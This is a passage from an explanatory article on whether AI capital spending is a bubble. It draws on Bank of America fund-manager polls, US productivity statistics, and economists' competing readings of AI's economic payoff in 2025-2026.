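Many others had strong opinions on AI spending without mentioning the survey. Elyas Galou, a strategist at Bank of America, told Axios that technology shares used to rise when a company announced more AI spending, but now fell. Galou added that the spending leaves companies less money for share buybacks, which had helped drive the market up since the financial crisis. That would give shareholders a reason to dislike the spending in the short run, whatever AI eventually does for productivity.

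Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, warned in November 2025 that the risk of a "potentially catastrophic" market and economic crisis was higher than at any time in 20 years. But Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said, "We can fund this plan." He expected the cloud unit to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Jassy knows Amazon's order book better than any outsider, but he also has to defend a very large budget.

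### The fund manager polls

Bank of America's monthly poll is the best record of how professional investors' views of AI capital spending changed. The bank's clients and other investors sign up, and each month some of them answer questions about the economy, their holdings and the biggest risks they see. One question is whether companies are investing too much or too little.

| | November 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
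|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 7–13 November | 6–12 February | 8–14 May | 6–12 November |
| Managers answering the global questions | 172 | 162 | 170 | 169 |
| Money they manage | $475 billion | $440 billion | $461 billion | $461 billion |
| Companies are overinvesting | net 20% | 35%, probably net | | 38%, probably net |
| AI shares are in a bubble | 53% | 44% | 40% | |
| An AI bubble is the biggest tail risk | 45% | 25% | 11% | 34% |
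| Companies should increase capital spending | | 20% | 25% | 16% |

A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great damage. Blank cells mark figures missing from the available accounts of the polls.

News reports give different sample sizes for the same poll because not everyone answers every part. For November 2025, Lichtenberg (2025), in *For the first time in 20 years, AI bubble fears*, reported 202 participants, while Bank of Scotland's *Fund managers remain bullish despite bubble fears and overvalued markets* gave 172. For February, Cingari (2026), in *AI Spending Bubble Fear Just Hit An All-Time High, BofA Survey Shows*, reported 190, while Masoni (2026), in *Global investors stay 'uber-bullish' but warn companies are overinvesting*, gave 162. In Bank of America's own report for May, *In It to Win It*, Hartnett and Shelekhin (2026) state that 200 people took part but only 170 answered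 the global questions.

The November 2025 result was the first since August 2005 in which more managers thought companies were investing too much than too little. The net figure of 20% is the percentage who said companies were overinvesting minus the percentage who said they were underinvesting. The share saying "too much" could therefore have been anywhere from 20%, if no one said "too little", to 60%, if everyone else did. Fi-Desk's *Investor Demand* described the result as "the majority (net 20%)", but the net figure does not show that most managers held that view.

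This probably explains how a "majority" in November could be followed by a "record" of only 35% in February. Several news reports gave the February figure as a plain share of investors, but *February 2026 Bank of America Global Fund Manager Survey* (atranicapital, 2026) called it a "record net 35%". If it was a net figure, the measure rose by 15 points in three months. If it was a plain share, the two numbers don't show how much opinion changed.

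A second 35% figure in the February poll, which is easy to confuse with the first, comes from a question about what companies should do with their cash. Cingari reported that 35% of respondents wanted companies to strengthen their balance sheets, for example by paying off debt, up from 26% in January. The share who wanted more capital spending fell from 34% to 20%. A manager could favor paying off debt without believing that companies had already invested too much.

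The managers' record level of concern cannot be a response to the executive survey, because they were polled between 6 and 12 February, before the NBER issued the survey. The poll came out on 17 February, the same day as Fortune's article on the executives, so any estimate of the survey's effect on that day's prices would also have to account for the poll.

The managers were also more optimistic about AI's effects than the executives. In November 2025, 53% of them believed that AI was already increasing productivity, but only 11% of firms in the executive survey reported any effect at about the same time. The two questions differ, since a manager may have been thinking of a few successful companies, while an executive was reporting on one firm. Even so, the survey should have been unwelcome news to about half of the managers, whom repeated press reports of disappointing returns had evidently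 not persuaded.

Between November and February, managers became more worried about overinvestment, but the proportion who thought AI shares were in a bubble fell from 53% to 44%, probably in part because the shares had become cheaper. By May, 40% saw a bubble, and managers held more technology shares, relative to their usual level, than at any time since February 2024.

In the latest poll, from November 2026, a record 38% of fund managers thought companies were overinvesting, and 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months (John, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, 2026). The share of managers holding more technology than usual, minus the share holding less, fell from 37% to 12%. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 noted in *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) that this did not mean managers had cut technology from 37%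 to 12% of their assets.

*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 38% of respondents in the same poll thought hyperscalers' bonds were the most likely source of a credit crisis, compared with 30% who chose private credit (loans from investment funds). Investors' attention had moved from whether AI would be profitable to whether the companies could keep borrowing in the meantime.

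These polls show what a group of investors thought, but give little indication of how much money moved as a result. The investors polled in February managed a total of $440 billion, about a tenth of Nvidia's market value.

### A bubble or an early investment

In a bubble, the price of an asset rises well above what its future earnings can justify, and keeps rising because buyers expect to sell at a still higher price. Companies can overinvest without a bubble if they overestimate demand. A bubble can also form around a technology that turns out to be very useful, if investors pay too much for the companies that supply it.

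The executive survey can't be used to determine whether AI spending is a bubble or an early investment that will pay off later. In either case, companies would at first spend heavily and earn little revenue, and their customers would see little benefit.

Revenue from outside customers is probably the best evidence of whether AI capital spending has a firm basis. If AI developers can pay for their computing only by raising more money from investors and suppliers, as in Brunnermeier's circle, those payments will stop when investors stop funding them. If businesses and consumers renew their contracts at prices that cover the full cost, the spending has a firmer basis. Meta gave mixed evidence in October 2026. It said its AI product Muse needed a great deal of computing power, and that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta forecast that this would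 make Muse profitable once its revenue had grown.

The price of rented computing power is another sign of whether companies have built too many data centres. Owners can charge enough to recover their costs as long as demand exceeds supply, but they would have to cut prices to fill idle machines if they had built too much. The *Financial Times* reported in July that growth was speeding up at the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which looks more like a shortage of capacity than a glut. But companies order more than they need during a shortage, so strong demand today is only a partial guide to demand when the new data centres open.

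The equipment also has to last until the gains arrive. Railway investors could wait decades for traffic to grow because the track lasted that long. A server bought in 2026 and written off over six years has to earn back its cost by 2032. If firms learn to use AI well only after that, the shareholders who paid for the first generation of chips may lose money even though the optimists were right about the technology. The buildings and power connections would keep more of their value.

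Later rounds of the executive survey could also help. If American executives were right to expect a gain of 2.25% over three years, the past gains they report should be well above 0.24% by 2028. If reported gains stay near 0.24% while forecasts remain high, investors would have reason to take the forecasts less seriously.

A cut in capital spending, which half of the fund managers now expect, would not necessarily mean that customer demand had weakened. Companies may also cut because lenders want higher interest rates or because chips have become more efficient. In October, all the signs from the companies were that spending would rise. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Alphabet had also signed purchase commitments worth $924 billion, so it could no longer easily reduce its spending.

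## Productivity statistics and company results beside the survey

Official statistics and company accounts also offer evidence on whether AI raises productivity. Two well-known economists drew opposite conclusions from this evidence on the weekend before the NBER issued the survey.

Torsten Slok wrote in Apollo's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*, the note that Rogelberg quoted in February, that AI was everywhere except in the incoming economic data. Slok saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins or expected earnings of the "S&P 493", the S&P 500 without the Magnificent Seven (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla). Slok's employer, Apollo Global Management, is an asset manager that sells private loans, stakes in private companies and other alternatives to listed shares, so it could gain customers if investors became wary of technology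 shares.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argued in the *Financial Times* that an AI productivity take-off was finally visible. Ma (2026) presented the two views together in a Fortune article published on 15 February, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*.

### How Brynjolfsson reached 2.7%

Labour productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours worked. On 11 February the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. Output had kept growing, and forecasters tracking incoming data put fourth-quarter economic growth at an annual rate of 3.7%. The economy had produced more with hardly any more workers, and Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% over the previous decade.

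The revision to jobs accounts for only a small part of the 2.7% productivity growth. It removed 403,000 jobs from the count, about 0.25% of the country's roughly 160 million payroll jobs, so the older count would still have given growth of nearly 2.5%. Most of the 2.7% comes from output growth, and the fourth-quarter output figure was still a forecast.

The official figures came out three weeks later, and the bureau soon revised them:

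| Official estimate | 2025 average compared with 2024 average | Fourth quarter 2025 compared with fourth quarter 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2026 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 24 March 2026 | 2.1% | 2.5% |

The first row is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the second from Floor Daily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). Brynjolfsson's estimate was close to the growth between the two fourth quarters but half a percentage point above the growth in the yearly average. The bureau revised its figures in March because output had grown at an annual rate of 1.5% in the fourth quarter, not 2.6%. That lowered the quarter's output by nearly 0.3%, which reduces growth between the fourth quarters by the full amount but changes only one of the four quarters in the yearly average.

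Productivity growth of just over 2% in 2025, the year Brynjolfsson identified as the turning point, was still well above the decade's average. But it was slower than in 2024, when productivity grew 3.0%, according to the March figures on CME Group's data page *US*.

The first official figures persuaded Jason Furman, a former White House economist and prominent sceptic, to agree with Brynjolfsson, according to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* by the economics blogger aleximas. Furman calculated that productivity was 2.2% above the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast just before the pandemic. The case rested partly on productivity growth of 2.8% over one year, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut to 2.5% less than three weeks later.

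### The latest figures

The latest official release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) of 8 December, puts US productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 4.9%, or about 1.2% within the quarter. The bureau's first estimate was an annual rate of 3.6%. Growth over the year to that quarter was 2.4%, up from the 2.1% in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and close to the 2.2% a year since 1947.

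A single quarter's figure deserves little weight. In March the bureau put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%, but it later described the 4.9% as the highest since the third quarter of 2020, so it must have revised the earlier figure down.

### Why strong growth need not come from AI

Output per hour rises when firms produce more in the same hours or the same amount in fewer hours. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck of the Washington research centre CSIS attributes the recent pickup to slower growth in hours. Productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4% a year since 2022. Output growth barely changed, while annual growth in labour slowed by about 1.3 percentage points. In the boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year.

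Luck argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to return, and later let their workforces shrink. Comparing industries, Luck found that those that had kept the most surplus workers later had the sharpest slowdown in hours. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, predicted the slowdown in hours or faster productivity growth. But the industry productivity figures ended in 2024, so they cannot be used to test a claim about 2025.

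Total factor productivity supports the same conclusion for a later period. Its growth is the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra labour and equipment. The San Francisco Fed also subtracts the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. By this measure, productivity grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5%.

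Spending by rich households may also have raised productivity, because a firm that sells more without hiring records higher productivity whether or not it uses AI. In January, Fortune (2026) reported the economist Michael Gapen's view that these households were propping up demand. Households earning over $150,000 bought 43% of new cars, up from 30% five years earlier.

Stephen Brown of Capital Economics saw clearer signs of AI in information and communication technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. This sector includes many of the companies that sell AI, so its gains are weak evidence that the companies' customers benefit. The Kansas City Fed looked for a wider effect by comparing each industry's productivity with the share of its firms that reported using AI, and found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the pickup in productivity.

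American executives in the survey credited AI with a productivity gain of 0.24% over three years, or 0.08 percentage points a year. Annual productivity growth had risen by about 1.1 points, so by their estimates AI could explain roughly 7% of the increase. If Brynjolfsson is right, either executives missed most of AI's effect or it came from firms that count for little in the survey. The second is possible because the survey weights firms by employment, so a company with huge sales and few staff adds far more to national output than to the survey's average. Brynjolfsson did describe a small group of "power users" who complete weeks of work in hours.

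### Solow's remark and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Slok deliberately echoed him in his line about AI. *The AI Moment?*, a San Francisco Fed speech, recalls that in the mid-1990s businesses were investing heavily in computers and software with little effect on official productivity figures. The comparison is less gloomy than it sounds, because American productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s.

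The productivity J-curve is one explanation for such a delay. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that a major new technology requires firms to retrain staff and redesign their work, and that statisticians do not count most of this work as output. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce 100 units a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its processes. Output falls from 10,000 units to 9,000, and measured productivity drops 10%, although the ten are creating something of value. If all 100 later return to production and make 108 units each, measured productivity rises 20% from its low point. The real improvement is 8%, so both the measured dip and the measured recovery are too large.

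The three economists estimated that counting such hidden investment tied to computers and software would put total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level.

Brynjolfsson thinks the United States is moving from this investment phase into a "harvest phase", but cautioned that only several more periods of sustained growth could confirm a trend. The J-curve argument about AI fits both weak figures now and strong figures later, so evidence can count against it only if it includes more specific predictions.

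One assumption is that firms in the dip have invested heavily. But the median firm in the Duke and Federal Reserve survey spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025, too little to noticeably lower its productivity. Staff time could be the larger investment, since employees may spend hours learning to use a cheap subscription. In that case, though, more executives should have reported a fall in sales per employee, unless early gains offset the lost time.

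The J-curve also implies that firms which adopted AI early and reorganised around it should pull ahead first. If firms that started in 2023 have no better sales per employee by 2028 than similar firms that started in 2026, that would be strong evidence against a J-curve for AI. A defender of the J-curve could reply that five years is too short. Aakash Kalyani, an economist at the St. Louis Fed, said that new technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread (Lichtenberg 2026, *Fed study*).

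Another reason Luck doubts the comparison with early computers is that hours worked were still rising between 1987 and 1995, whereas he attributes today's productivity growth to falling hours. The December release weakens this objection slightly, because hours rose 0.2% over the latest year and output rose 2.6%.

### What company records add

Kalyani, Serdar Ozkan and Nicholas Sullivan studied what executives told investors in about 490,000 earnings calls by 5,198 American companies from 2000 to 2025. According to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), they first extracted every sentence containing a word such as "productive" or "efficiency", along with the sentences around it. They then had a small open-source language model discard irrelevant passages and label the rest by whether they involved AI, whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the change was in the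 past, present or future. This left about 911,000 sentences.

The share of these sentences that mentioned AI rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to about 15% by the end of 2025. Of those that mentioned AI, 95% described productivity as increasing, but about 95% also referred to future gains. Roughly three-quarters of the sentences that did not mention AI referred to the future.

The pattern was the same in 2023 and 2025. This fits poorly with the idea that companies began to reap gains from AI in 2025, because executives who had already seen gains would have had good reason to tell their shareholders. Still, their optimism was more than talk, since Kalyani and Huiyu Li found that companies which spoke positively about AI had raised their investment much faster than others by 2025. Much of that increase came from the largest technology firms building AI infrastructure, so it is weak evidence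 about the companies that buy AI.

Ozkan suggested to Lichtenberg that falling prices may hide some gains. If AI makes advertisements cheap to produce, each one also becomes less valuable. Statisticians estimate real output by dividing revenue by a price index, so they will record no gain if the index doesn't reflect the fall in price.

Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh (not the Fortune reporter of the same surname), studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs over five years, along with financial reports and millions of employee reviews from Glassdoor. Ma wrote in Fortune in August that layoffs attributed to AI became more frequent as AI investments did, but the average share price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero. Comments about AI in the employee reviews were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and became more negative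 after such layoffs.

Ma's team also found that managers' tone in about 10,000 earnings calls had no significant relationship to their firms' productivity, whereas employees' feelings about AI had a strong one. Ma concluded that fear of losing jobs destroys the conditions in which AI could help. The correlation doesn't establish this, because employees may like AI better at companies where it works well. The finding about managers is more useful here because it gives investors a reason to discount optimism on earnings calls.

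Ma credits the article's headline figure, that 90% of executives had seen no productivity gain from AI, to an Atlanta Fed study. That study is almost certainly the February executive survey, whose March abstract has a matching figure, so treating the August headline as new evidence would count the survey twice.

Two European studies that aleximas summarised give mixed results. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official records for 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out effects larger than 2%. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues used data on more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024 and estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. They matched European firms with comparable American ones to separate the effect of AI from the tendency of better firms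 to adopt it. Much of the data predates ChatGPT, so the result may concern older kinds of AI.

### From "painful repricing" to "zero financial payoff"

Slok became gloomier during 2026. In *AI*, a note dated 30 June, Slok (2026) argued that the value of AI companies rests entirely on the promise of higher margins in the S&P 493. He wrote that if productivity took five years to rise rather than five months, shares priced for quick growth would face a "painful repricing".

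A delay in earnings can by itself lower what investors will pay. Suppose they require a return of 8% and expect a project to earn $10 a year forever, starting next year. They will value it at $125. If they learn that the same earnings will start five years later, they will pay only about $85, or 32% less. The Decoder pointed out that Slok's chart of the gap between expected and actual earnings showed an illustrative scenario of this kind, not a forecast based on company data.

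Slok based his argument on profit-margin data. Rogelberg (2026), in *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype*, reported that margins at the Magnificent Seven rose from around 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while those of the other companies stayed near 10%. In August, Slok (2026) broke down the second group by industry in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*. Margins remained near 6% at makers of consumer staples, and those in health care had halved since 2015.

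Slok had qualified his view with "maybe" in February, but by 24 October he was writing, in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak* that Slok also said inflation-adjusted revenue per worker was flat in the S&P 493 and mainstream companies were beginning to treat AI as a cost to control.

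Flat margins are weaker evidence than that phrase implies. Margins might have fallen without AI, and an average over 493 companies can hide large gains at some of them. Companies may also have passed the benefit to customers because of competition, so Slok's figures are better evidence about profits than about productivity.

Nine days before Slok's October note, Jeremy Pearce of the New York Fed published an analysis that found faster growth among American listed companies as a whole. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Higher revenue per worker leaves the wage question unanswered* that these companies' revenue per worker, after inflation, grew by 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.7% a year in the previous decade. Operating margins rose from roughly 16% to 18%. But Pearce's figures include the technology giants, which may account for much of the improvement, and the period starts three years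 before ChatGPT's release.

Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, was more hopeful two days after Slok's note, and expected AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits across the economy. He also reported that American service industries with more AI users now had slower employment growth, a link that Luck had not found in earlier data. He thought one way the investment could pay off was by disrupting jobs, which would hurt the economy at first.

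### Why suppliers can prosper before their customers

The big cloud businesses could grow strongly in 2026 even if most executives saw no gain from AI, because suppliers' revenue is small compared with their customers' output. Suppose firms in the survey's four countries, with a combined output of about $41 trillion, raised their yearly spending on AI from $50 billion to $100 billion. Suppliers' revenue would double, but customers would need a gain of only 0.12% of output to cover the extra cost, which is far too little for most executives to notice.

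Customers also pay for AI before they benefit from it. Rogelberg described how the digital services company Ricoh used AI to process insurance claims. Ricoh paid about $500,000 to consultants and $200,000 a month in AI fees, and at first the work cost three times as much as doing it by hand. The division's productivity eventually tripled, but its AI supplier earned revenue from the start.

Customers' use of AI adds to suppliers' sales, but some customers may never turn it into sales of their own. A Boston Consulting Group survey of about 12,000 employees, also cited by Rogelberg, found that 42% saved eight hours a week by using AI regularly. Most had little or no guidance on what to do with the time. At Meta and other technology companies, internal rankings of AI use led some employees to use AI for its own sake.

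Sales between the large technology companies can also raise their combined profits temporarily. If Microsoft buys $6 billion of chips from Nvidia, Nvidia records the whole sale at once, while Microsoft spreads the cost over six years. In the first year the purchase adds far more to Nvidia's profit than it takes from Microsoft's, which helps explain why the Magnificent Seven's combined margin rose so quickly.

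Total spending on AI has so far risen despite falling prices. AI companies charge business users by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. In June, Slok (2026) reported in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while total spending on tokens had roughly doubled since late 2025. In October he wrote that venture-backed companies were still raising their spending as mainstream companies pulled back.
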